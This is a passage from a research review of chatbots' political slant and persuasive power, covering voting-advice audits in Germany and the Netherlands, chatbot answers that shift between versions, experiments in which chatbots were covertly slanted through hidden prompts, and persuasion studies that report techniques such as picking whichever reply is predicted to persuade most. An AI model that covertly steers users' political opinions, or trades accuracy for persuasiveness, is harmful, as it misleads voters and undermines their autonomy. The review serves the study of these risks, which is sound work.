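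For the real parties, Atkinson and Saproza used positions from the Chapel Hill survey, in which experts on each country place its parties on such scales. What they call the expert model, their stand-in for a conventional voting advice application, selects the party with the highest congruence.

Gemini picked the same party as the expert model for just under 70 percent of voters. For just over half of voters, it picked a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. It picked the party they had voted for in just over a third of cases and a worse match in about 12 percent. The average gain was 7.84 points, equivalent to a party being about 1.5 points closer to the voter on an issue of the highest importance.

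The predicted gain was 43 percent higher for voters with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32 percent higher for the least educated than for the most educated. These groups had more to gain because their votes had matched their stated views less well to begin with. Gemini didn't advise them any better, since how far its recommendations fell short of the best available party didn't vary with interest or education.

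Atkinson and Saproza argue that chatbots could reach the voters who need such help, whereas the users of voting advice applications are mostly young, educated and interested in politics. The surveys so far offer little evidence that chatbots are reaching the voters who need help. In the United States, undecided voters were less likely than others to expect to consult a chatbot, and across many countries people who are extremely interested in news were among the most likely to get news from a chatbot.

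The gains are also based on only three issues, which leave out most of what people vote on, including candidates and a party's record in office. A voter who knowingly chose a party for its competence would be counted as making a better choice with the advice. The gains are hypothetical, because no respondent saw a recommendation.

Gemini usually picked the correct side of politics but often the wrong party on that side, and its errors varied by party. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of voters, about 1.5 times as often as the expert model did and almost twice the 15 percent of respondents who had voted for it. Most of the extra recommendations went to people whom the expert model matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2 percent of voters, compared with 5 percent in the expert model, and sent most of the party's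 natural voters to the Social Democrats. It hardly ever suggested the smaller BSW.

Atkinson and Saproza reran the whole exercise to see whether chance explained these results. Gemini recommended the same party again in 85 percent of cases, so about one voter in seven would have received different advice by asking twice. But the totals for each party barely changed, so chance doesn't explain the tilt towards the AfD.

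The left lean that other researchers report doesn't explain the skew either, since it should have produced the opposite pattern. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training text than smaller parties, or that Gemini may treat the CDU/CSU as softer on immigration than the experts do. They can't tell which, and they regard this lack of transparency as the main argument against using chatbots in this way. The skew may also be specific to the model and the task. In an earlier study they cite, ChatGPT 3.5 overestimated support for Die Linke and the Greens when predicting Germans' 2017 votes from their social background and party loyalties.

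### The Dutch warning

A few days before the Dutch election of October 29, 2025, the country's data protection authority told voters not to use chatbots for voting advice. It based this warning on a test that compared four chatbots with two voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, the authority gave 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat.

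Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 percent of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 percent. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the two parties' shares at 30 and 25 percent. Every party had the same number of profiles, so with 15 parties in parliament, correct matching would have put these two first in about 13 percent of cases. The Christian Democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

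The pattern resembles the German one. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said that one party on each side "kind of sucked up all the votes" there. He suggested that because chatbots work by predicting likely words, a large party is a safe choice for them. But the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with comparatively little media coverage, surprisingly often, which does not fit this explanation well.

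The authority and the German study reached different conclusions partly because they made different comparisons. The authority compared chatbots with tools built for the purpose and found them much worse. Atkinson and Saproza also compared Gemini's advice with how people had voted, and by that standard the advice often helped. The Dutch task was also harder, with about twice as many parties, some of them close together on most issues.

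A smaller Dutch test shows how much the answer depends on what the user writes. In the test, described in IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*, 47 employees of the radio station BNR asked four chatbots whom to vote for "if I want the Netherlands to do well," and told them to name only one party. ChatGPT named the progressive-liberal D66 in three-quarters of cases, and Grok usually named the conservative-liberal VVD. Gemini's answer varied, partly with the person's chat history, and Copilot declined to answer. Yet D66 and the VVD seldom came first in the authority's test, where the chatbots received a voter's opinions. The BNR employees had given no opinions, so the recommendation had to come from the model's own defaults, and a user who followed it would be leaving the choice almost entirely to the chatbot.

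### Rules against recommending candidates

Atkinson and Saproza recount that before the 2024 American election, OpenAI wrote that it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly." The models they tried usually recommended a party when pressed. About a year after OpenAI described its rule, ChatGPT gave the BNR employees a party's name. Claude advised the Los Angeles voter to choose Karen Bass, while ChatGPT declined to tell the West Virginia voter how to vote.

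Other published instructions concern neutrality more than recommendations. A 2025 system prompt for Grok, which Khetan and Khetan quote, lets the model ignore the restrictions in political questions that force "a certain format or partisan response" and give a non-partisan answer. BNR's demand for a single party name looks like that kind of restriction, but Grok usually complied. Google and Anthropic told the newspaper whose test Digital Trends describes that they build their chatbots not to favour a political side, but only an audit can show how far they succeed.

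The Dutch authority wants providers to block all voting advice. Van der Burgt compared requests for it with requests for help making weapons, which chatbots already refuse. The authority also argues that AI systems that give such advice should meet the European Union's strict requirements for high-risk systems. Refusing to name a party would have prevented the answers BNR received, but it wouldn't remove any slant from the comparisons and summaries that most people ask for, which chatbots would still provide.

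Providers also face political pressure over which way their models lean. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, according to The New Republic, it said that leading models leaned left and advertised that Llama 4's lean was "comparable to Grok." A few months later, President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying models that fail his administration's test of "ideological neutrality." A company can therefore have a commercial reason to move its chatbot's answers to the right, whether or not that makes them fairer.

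### Answers that change without notice

An audit describes a chatbot's answers at one time, and those answers can change. Vasilyev summarises studies that tracked such changes. Cen and colleagues queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 election season and found both gradual drift and sudden jumps. Some jumps coincided with known updates, but others remained unexplained. Nogueira and colleagues queried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right, often when a new version came out, and more hedging over time.

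Vasilyev's own month of data shows what such changes look like from the user's side. For most of the chatbots, scores drifted so slowly that waiting 25 days changed a judgment less than switching to another company's chatbot. But he also found three abrupt changes in the services:

- Mistral moved his account to a new interface in late September. Its scores became milder overnight, and its stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale.
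- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later cutoff date for its knowledge than usual. On those days it also rated the reforms as less consequential and less contested.
- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 gave far more neutral answers. It scored between 8 and 14 percent of presidential actions at exactly zero, compared with at most 2.5 percent at other times.

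Vasilyev doesn't know what caused the change in Opus 5, which appeared only in the model's judgments. None of the three changes was plainly partisan. The Opus scores, for instance, moved towards zero for all four administrations. But the changes show that a company can alter a chatbot's political judgments for days, perhaps unintentionally, without changing the name users see.

The best-documented case of a changed instruction is Grok's "white genocide" episode of May 2025. According to xAI, an unauthorised edit directed the chatbot to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up South Africa even when people had asked about other things. One edit can therefore alter what a chatbot tells everyone who uses it. People noticed this one quickly because the subject was so out of place. An edit that slightly tilted only the answers to political questions would be far harder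 to spot, and only experiments with users can show whether ordinary users would notice it.

### What campaigns can do to the answers

Campaigns have reasons to influence what chatbots write about them. Consultants who once helped clients rise in Google's results now also offer generative engine optimisation, the practice of arranging web content so that AI systems find and repeat it. Tim Chambers, who heads Dewey Digital, the firm that carried out this audit, says there is much to learn from its midterm data in preparing "AI strategies", so the firm also has an interest in the business of shaping answers.

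The data suggest that a campaign can't do much to influence chatbots' answers through its own website. Campaign sites made up 4.6 percent of the nearly 1.6 million citations in the answers, compared with 17 percent for local and regional news outlets and 10.8 percent for national outlets. But the balance can shift quickly. In October, the AI services cited social media much less than before, and campaign sites overtook it, with about two and a half times as many citations. Citation counts are also a rough measure of influence, because one page may supply only a candidate's age and another the whole argument of an answer.

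A campaign may have more influence over the questions voters ask. When the researchers asked about the main attacks on Democratic candidates in ten decisive races, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18 to 4 percent of citations, while local news rose to 31 percent and partisan outlets, social media and fact-checkers all gained. An advertisement that sends voters to a chatbot with a hostile question could therefore change which sources they get, even if the campaign does nothing to alter the chatbot. The researchers asked no such questions about Republicans, so their figures can't show whether the effect is the same for both parties.

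Velez also expects current tools to favour candidates who are more vocal. He would prefer election tools that draw on a curated, verified database rather than the open web. A German team built a similar tool, Wahl.Chat, before the February 2025 election. It relies on party manifestos, attributes each claim to the party that made it, and tells the user when a party has not addressed the question. Michel Schimpf, who launched it, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a determined user can still nudge it into biased answers.

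## Experiments with slanted chatbots

Researchers have built slanted chatbots and presented them to volunteers as ordinary assistants, to test whether people notice the slant and whether it changes their minds. These experiments come closest to testing the effect of unnoticed bias, though several used topics that few voters have thought about.

### Three versions of one chatbot

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They randomly gave 95 participants a liberal chatbot, 93 a conservative one and 111 a neutral one. Participants knew they would be talking to an AI language model, but not that it might be biased.

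All three chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and differed only in a hidden instruction sent with every message. The liberal chatbot had to respond as a "radical left US Democrat" and the conservative one as a "radical right US Republican." The instruction also specified which side each should take on the topic and barred words such as "liberal" or "Republican" that would reveal the slant. On the Political Compass Test, a 62-question survey of political views, the neutral chatbot declined to take a position on 76 percent of the questions, the conservative one on 6 percent and the liberal one on none. The slant was probably much stronger than the slant a commercial chatbot acquires in training.

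In the opinion task, each participant discussed two little-known policies with a chatbot. Conservatives usually support one of them, either covenant marriage (which requires counselling beforehand and makes divorce harder) or unilateralism in foreign policy. Liberals usually support the other, either zoning for apartment buildings or the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trafficking in wildlife and plants. For each policy, participants rated their agreement before and after exchanging at least three messages with the chatbot. About 81 percent of participants opened by asking what the policy was, and only about 6 percent asked for the chatbot's opinion.

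The table shows how far each group moved compared with members of the same party who used the neutral chatbot. Positive numbers are shifts in the conservative direction and negative numbers are shifts in the liberal direction. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Policy | Participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative-backed | Democrats | −0.85* | +0.98* |
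| Conservative-backed | Republicans | −0.79* | +0.19 |
| Liberal-backed | Democrats | +0.01 | +1.44* |
| Liberal-backed | Republicans | +0.20 | +1.42* |

The numbers are logistic regression coefficients, and raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. For Democrats who discussed a liberal-backed policy with the conservative chatbot, e^1.44 is about 4.2, so their odds of a larger shift to the right were about four times those of Democrats who used the neutral chatbot.

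Five of the eight comparisons show a clear effect, and in three of those five the chatbot moved people away from their own party's position. Fisher and colleagues think the other three don't because opinions had little room to move further. Republicans already agreed with the conservative-backed policies before talking to the conservative chatbot. On zoning and the Lacey Act, the neutral chatbot had already moved both parties in the liberal direction, so the liberal chatbot could add little. A chatbot with no partisan instruction can evidently change opinions too, perhaps because even a plain description of the Lacey Act, a law against wildlife trafficking, makes it sound like a good idea.

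### Spending a city's money

In the budget task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among four departments. Conservatives tend to favour more money for public safety and veterans, and liberals for education and welfare. Participants submitted a first budget, read the chatbot's comments on it, discussed it and submitted a final one. The largest changes came when the chatbot opposed the participant's party. They appear here in percentage points of the budget:

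| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Between their first and final budgets, both groups moved about 8.4 points, or a twelfth of the budget, to the departments that the other party favours. Only four of the eight changes (four departments for each group) differed significantly from the changes that people made with the neutral chatbot: the Democrats' changes for education and veterans, and the Republicans' changes for education and public safety. Both groups' changes for welfare came close to a significant difference.

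Fisher and colleagues reproduce several of the conversations. In one, a Republican with the liberal chatbot first gave 30 percent each to education, public safety and veterans, and 10 percent to welfare. The chatbot recommended prioritising education and welfare because they address the root causes of problems. The participant answered that veterans mattered more than welfare, since so many come home with post-traumatic stress. The chatbot agreed that veterans needed support but also recommended welfare. When the participant objected that welfare encourages people to live off it instead of getting a job, the chatbot described it as temporary help that gets people back on their feet. The participant then asked whether people on welfare have a deadline for finding work, and the chatbot replied that many programmes have time limits and work requirements. In the final budget, education got 40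 percent, veterans 30, welfare 20 and public safety 10.

This person argued with the chatbot twice, kept the veterans' share intact, and asked a factual question relevant to their objection to welfare. But they took all 20 points for education and welfare from public safety, cutting its budget by two-thirds. The two had hardly discussed public safety, which the chatbot mentioned once, as important but less urgent than root causes. Some other participants became frustrated with a chatbot from the opposing political side and argued with it to the end.

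No weight of advice can be calculated for these budgets because the hidden instructions barred the chatbots from giving exact numbers. The researchers had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in each conversation, such as appeals to values or to authority, and found no significant difference between the slanted chatbots and the neutral one. The chatbots did differ in which aspects of the budget they stressed, with the conservative one focusing on security and the debt owed to veterans, and the liberal one on fairness and people in need. GeekWire reported that this framing had more impact than the persuasion techniques, but the study measured only how often each appeared, not its effect on participants.

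### Who noticed, and whether it helped

After both tasks, the researchers asked whether the chatbots had been "biased in any way." Of the people with a slanted chatbot, 54 percent answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes," and the share was the same in each party. Counts in the paper's appendix imply that about 15 percent of people with the neutral chatbot gave one of those answers, so most people who reported bias in a slanted chatbot were probably reacting to a real slant. Still, nearly half missed the slant, even though the chatbot had been instructed to answer like a radical. The question also didn't cover which way the chatbot leaned, so some of the 54 percent may have been wrong about the direction.

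Fisher and colleagues conclude that noticing the bias did not reduce its influence, but their regressions were not set up to detect such a reduction. They include noticing as a separate term alongside the chatbot's slant. That term measures whether people who noticed the bias moved further left or right overall, not whether the chatbot influenced them less. Because one chatbot was slanted left and the other right, reductions in their influence could cancel out. Detecting them would require an interaction term, which allows the slant to have a different effect on people who noticed it.

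The researchers acknowledge two other problems. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and people judged the bias after the conversation, so their reaction to the chatbot may have affected their judgment. Someone who resisted its arguments has more reason to call it biased than someone who found them convincing. A better test is to vary what people are told beforehand. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) did this and found that telling people that ChatGPT leans against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28 percent.

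The study's most hopeful finding is that people who knew more about AI seemed less susceptible, but only one of twelve tests across the two tasks supported this at the usual 5 percent threshold. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI against the general public's, and 32 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans said they knew more than most. The significant result was among Democrats discussing conservative-backed policies, where the coefficient for claiming more knowledge was −0.79 (p = 0.01). Two other tests came close to the threshold.

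This analysis has the same flaw as the one on noticing. The −0.79 means that Democrats who claimed more AI knowledge moved further in the liberal direction, averaged over all three chatbots, which would be resistance to the conservative chatbot but compliance with the liberal one. These Democrats were also about six years younger on average than other Democrats, and the Republicans who claimed more knowledge had more education than other Republicans, so the results may reflect something other than AI knowledge. Fisher told GeekWire that "AI education could be a robust way to mitigate these effects," but this experiment is only weak evidence for that. Testing it would require randomly assigning people to receive AI lessons.

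### Slant from training and slant from a prompt

Few people will use a chatbot instructed to answer like a radical, but many more use one with whatever slant its training left. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of slant in a preregistered experiment with 1,912 Americans, reported in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*.

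Participants read short summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. One group read summaries from Wikipedia. A second read summaries that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in the role of a historian and teacher, with no political instruction. The other two groups read summaries that GPT-4o wrote after the researchers had it adopt liberal or conservative opinions taken from survey data. All versions were factually accurate. Afterwards, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

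| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | +0.14 SD |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 SD |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 SD |

All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant. The slant from training moved readers about half as far as the prompted liberal slant, and about as far as the prompted conservative slant but in the opposite direction. The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have written less persuasive conservative summaries because the instruction conflicted with its existing slant.

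The result for training slant is less certain than the other two. When the researchers split readers by ideology, the uninstructed summaries had no significant effect in any group. The study also used Wikipedia as its baseline, so it can show that GPT-4o's summaries had a more liberal effect than Wikipedia's text, but not whether either is neutral. Participants only read a text, so they couldn't question it as they could a chatbot.

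The researchers chose these events because few people know about them. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Karell had half expected to find nothing and called the effects modest. He said the September 11 attacks or the January 6 riot would probably have produced no effect, because people already have firm views about them.

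### Talking about Biden and Trump

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 695 registered American voters discuss the policies of presidential candidates Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, over five exchanges. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone or to favour a candidate, but all three favoured Biden in their answers, even when talking to Trump supporters. Before and after the conversation, participants divided 100 points between the candidates to show how far they leaned towards each.

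The average for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4. People who started at exactly 50 moved to 54.2 on average, and Trump supporters went from 8.1 to 10.6. Biden supporters stayed at 93.1, partly because many had already given him all 100 points. A control group of 240 people wrote down their thoughts about the candidates instead of talking to a chatbot. Compared with this group, chatbot users moved 1.5 points (Llama) to 2.3 points (GPT-4) towards Biden.

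The study is better known for a larger figure, a rise in Biden's margin over Trump from 0.7 to 4.6 percent. To calculate it, the researchers counted anyone above 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote to Biden's margin. The comparison with the control group gives a better idea of the effect, but Potter and colleagues describe that group as additional data, so they may not have assigned people to it at random along with the others.

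It is also unclear whether the models' slant caused the shift. GPT-4 was the least pro-Biden of the three models and had the largest effect. More pro-Biden answers went with larger shifts among undecided voters but not among Trump supporters, some of whom became more attached to Trump after reading obviously slanted answers. A less obvious slant may be more persuasive to a candidate's opponents. One Trump supporter who had moved towards Biden wrote that the chatbot had made valid points against Biden and "wasn't biased."

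The participants' attitudes to AI are more direct evidence about trust. Those who were more excited than concerned about AI moved 2.6 points towards Biden, while those who distrusted it moved 1.0 points. This suggests that trust made the difference but doesn't prove it, because people who like AI may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that chatbots sway people without being instructed to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position on average. The whole effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side, which shifted attitudes by more than 10 points compared with conversations without that instruction. The researchers detected no effect in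 the uninstructed conversations, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had registered in advance as meaningful. People's familiarity with AI models made no detectable difference, which is further reason to doubt Fisher and colleagues' result on AI knowledge.

The conflict with *Hidden Persuaders* may arise because the conversations covered different subjects. Aldahoul and colleagues also measured the positions of 43 models and found that a model can be further left than strong Democrats on one issue and further right than strong Republicans on another. But the models that Potter and colleagues tested nearly all agreed on the choice between Biden and Trump. The effect could also be real but small, as 2 points out of 100 might be less than Aldahoul and colleagues considered meaningful. Either way, the evidence that a deliberate slant changes opinions is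 much stronger than the evidence that an ordinary model's slant does.

### Writing with a biased assistant

The first experiments on hidden slant tested tools that finish people's sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, an AIhub article, that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to hold the assistant's opinion in a survey afterwards. Waldron adds that most of them did not notice the bias.

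Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University then led members of the same team in two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. The results appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 and are described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first experiment, people wrote about standardized testing in schools while an assistant running on GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than those of people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions.

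Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and this changed their opinions less. If people were only learning from good arguments, the list should have worked about as well, so the tool had an effect beyond that of its arguments. That extra effect could occur without trust in AI. People who write something may come to believe it because they want to be consistent, or because they infer their opinions from their own words. Williams-Ceci said the experiments could not show which process was at work.

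The second experiment used GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Most participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced and denied being influenced.

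Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not make the shift smaller, and neither did telling others right afterwards. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that people can fail to discount a source after learning that it is slanted, and it conflicts with the 28 percent reduction from telling people that ChatGPT opposes their party. The results may differ because someone who learns that a chatbot opposes their party knows which way to correct and has a motive to do so.

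### Learning or blind trust

A change of opinion after one of these conversations may be ordinary learning. In another exchange that Fisher and colleagues reproduce, a Republican asked the conservative chatbot about zoning for apartment buildings and at first liked the idea because it would help people who can't afford to buy a home. The chatbot agreed that it would, but raised concerns about overcrowding, traffic and property values. The participant suggested that expensive buildings wouldn't cause much trouble, and the chatbot answered that they would still bring traffic and strain local services. The participant said the chatbot had made "some great points" and withdrew their support.

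These are real objections, and someone hearing them for the first time is right to take them seriously. If participants made a mistake, it was not suspecting that the chatbot was choosing its points to suit one side. They had little reason to suspect this, because the instructions described the chatbot as a modern language model "like ChatGPT" and did not mention that it had been told to favor one side. Since the liberal and conservative chatbots moved people in opposite directions, at least some participants over-relied on them, giving an unfair account more weight than it deserved. The experiment offers less evidence of blind trust. Nearly half of the participants missed the slant, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone checked the answers elsewhere, and their analysis can't show whether those who noticed the slant discounted the answers.

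People also had little reason to be careful. An imaginary mayor's budget has no effect on real schools or police stations, and a person who would check a claim before voting may not bother in a study that pays by the hour. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election, but the experiments measured opinions on issues such as fracking, not votes. Potter and colleagues did record candidate preferences, but only in a survey, months before anyone could vote.

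The experiments also guaranteed a political conversation. Fisher and colleagues required at least three messages on each subject, whereas people in daily life may never raise it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a chatbot that slipped political arguments into people's ordinary use over eight weeks had a small effect on their views.

The experiments also don't show how long the changes last. Potter, Fisher, Shu and their colleagues all measured opinions within the same session, and Williams-Ceci's team measured only short-term effects. An opinion about covenant marriage that someone formed ten minutes ago, from a single source, could easily disappear within a week. But small effects could also build up over many conversations, as Karell suggests, which a single session can't rule out.

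### What newer models have confirmed

The models in the experiments by Fisher, Potter, Shu and their colleagues all date from 2023 or 2024, and companies have replaced them several times since. Some of the findings have held up across model generations. Slant from hidden instructions or biased suggestions moved opinions in experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in conversations, essays and summaries. The finding that most people overlook a writing assistant's bias also held with newer models and more political topics. Researchers found an influence of slant from training in two experiments, but not in the one by Aldahoul and colleagues.

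Most tests of more recent models have studied open argument. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 all changed participants' opinions when researchers told the models to argue against those opinions. This shows that newer models can persuade people, but not whether people would notice a slant they weren't told about.

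Slant may be no easier to notice in newer models, because it can be hard to see in a single conversation. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a test in which a leading model received pairs of prompts with the same structure, one about a left-wing topic and one about a right-wing topic. The answers differed markedly in engagement, emphasis and tone. The researchers could see this by comparing both answers, but a voter who asks about one party's tax plan usually sees only one.

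## Experiments with chatbots told to persuade

The slanted chatbots described so far passed as ordinary assistants. Researchers have also run much larger experiments in which a chatbot openly argues for one side of a political question. Someone who spends ten minutes hearing a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris can usually tell which side it is on, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether people notice a slant. They provide better evidence about whether people check a chatbot's claims, because several research teams also recorded which claims were false.

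### Three national elections and a ballot measure

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published the best-known election experiments in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers told the model to stay respectful, rely on facts and fit its arguments to each participant's stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland around their 2025 elections, and in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

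In the American election, talking to a chatbot raised support for its candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People who began on the other side moved the most. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about 10 points, both in their attitudes and in how they said they would vote. The shift in Massachusetts also reached double digits, probably because few voters had settled views on psychedelics.

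Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, so the chatbots appear to do better than campaigns usually do. But the comparison with the American result is loose, because a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale still votes for Trump. A month later, roughly a third of the chatbots' effect remained.

Conversations about policy moved people more than conversations about the candidates' personalities. Lin and colleagues also looked for 27 persuasion techniques in the chatbots' messages, and found that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. The chatbots used emotional appeals and direct calls to vote less often, and with less success. These are correlations, and a chatbot may choose its technique according to how receptive the person seems. The team therefore also forbade the chatbots to use facts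 and evidence, which made them less persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reasonably objects that avoiding facts may make a model worse at conversation in general.

Lin and colleagues checked thousands of the chatbots' statements and found most of them accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. This held across countries and models, even though the researchers had told every model to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suspect that the models have more information about one side's case than the other's. A voter who asks a chatbot for the best case for each candidate may get a less reliable answer for the candidate on the right, with no sign of the difference in the chatbot's tone.

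### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared ways to make a chatbot more persuasive. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political statements. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for an assigned position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

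Talking with GPT-4o moved people's views about 3 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, which moved them 6.1 points. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained.

The table shows what different changes to the chatbot added, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | +1.6 |
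| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most, open models | 7.3 | +2.3 |
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most, commercial models | 9.8 | +0.6 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | 7.3 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | +0.4 |

The gains from extra training came almost entirely from one technique. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Training a chatbot to imitate earlier successful conversations did little. Hackenburg and colleagues report that further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, but the average gain was about a third for the open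 models and much less for the commercial models, perhaps because the commercial models' draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

Reply selection made a small version of Meta's Llama, with 8 billion parameters, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a campaign or a foreign government could use one without a large company's cooperation, and the company's safeguards wouldn't stop them.

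Model size mattered less. Among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were reliably more persuasive, but among commercial models, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers would expect a smaller gain from multiplying computing power by a hundred. They couldn't see what OpenAI had changed in training, so a company can evidently make its chatbot more persuasive without outsiders knowing how, and possibly without intending to.

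Personalisation also did less than many people feared after Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that claimed to have targeted voters by their psychology in 2016. The researchers gave the models each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions trained them on nine further details such as age and party. None of these versions increased the persuasive effect by more than a point.

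For the prompting test, the researchers gave each model one of eight instructions. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible, and the others described strategies such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most effective, 27 percent more persuasive than the plain one. Moral appeals and deep canvassing both did worse than the plain instruction. In deep canvassing, human campaigners ask people about their own experiences and listen without judging.

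Factual claims seem to explain much of the rest of the table too. Changes that made a chatbot more persuasive generally also increased the number of checkable claims in its messages. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims in a conversation when told to use evidence, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

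### More claims, more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search check 466,769 claims from these conversations, and it rated 81 percent of them as more accurate than not. On a sample of the claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent when researchers told it to use evidence, and GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by a similar amount. Selecting replies for persuasiveness lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. The newer GPT-4o was about 12 points less accurate overall than the older, less persuasive one, and GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

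The researchers estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, training and instructions. Such a chatbot would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. A person would therefore encounter about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

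False claims don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. The researchers told one large Llama model to make information up. It made slightly more false claims than a model told to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive either. A persuader therefore has little reason to lie, or to take care to avoid errors. The errors probably occur because a chatbot pushed to produce more and more evidence runs short of good evidence.

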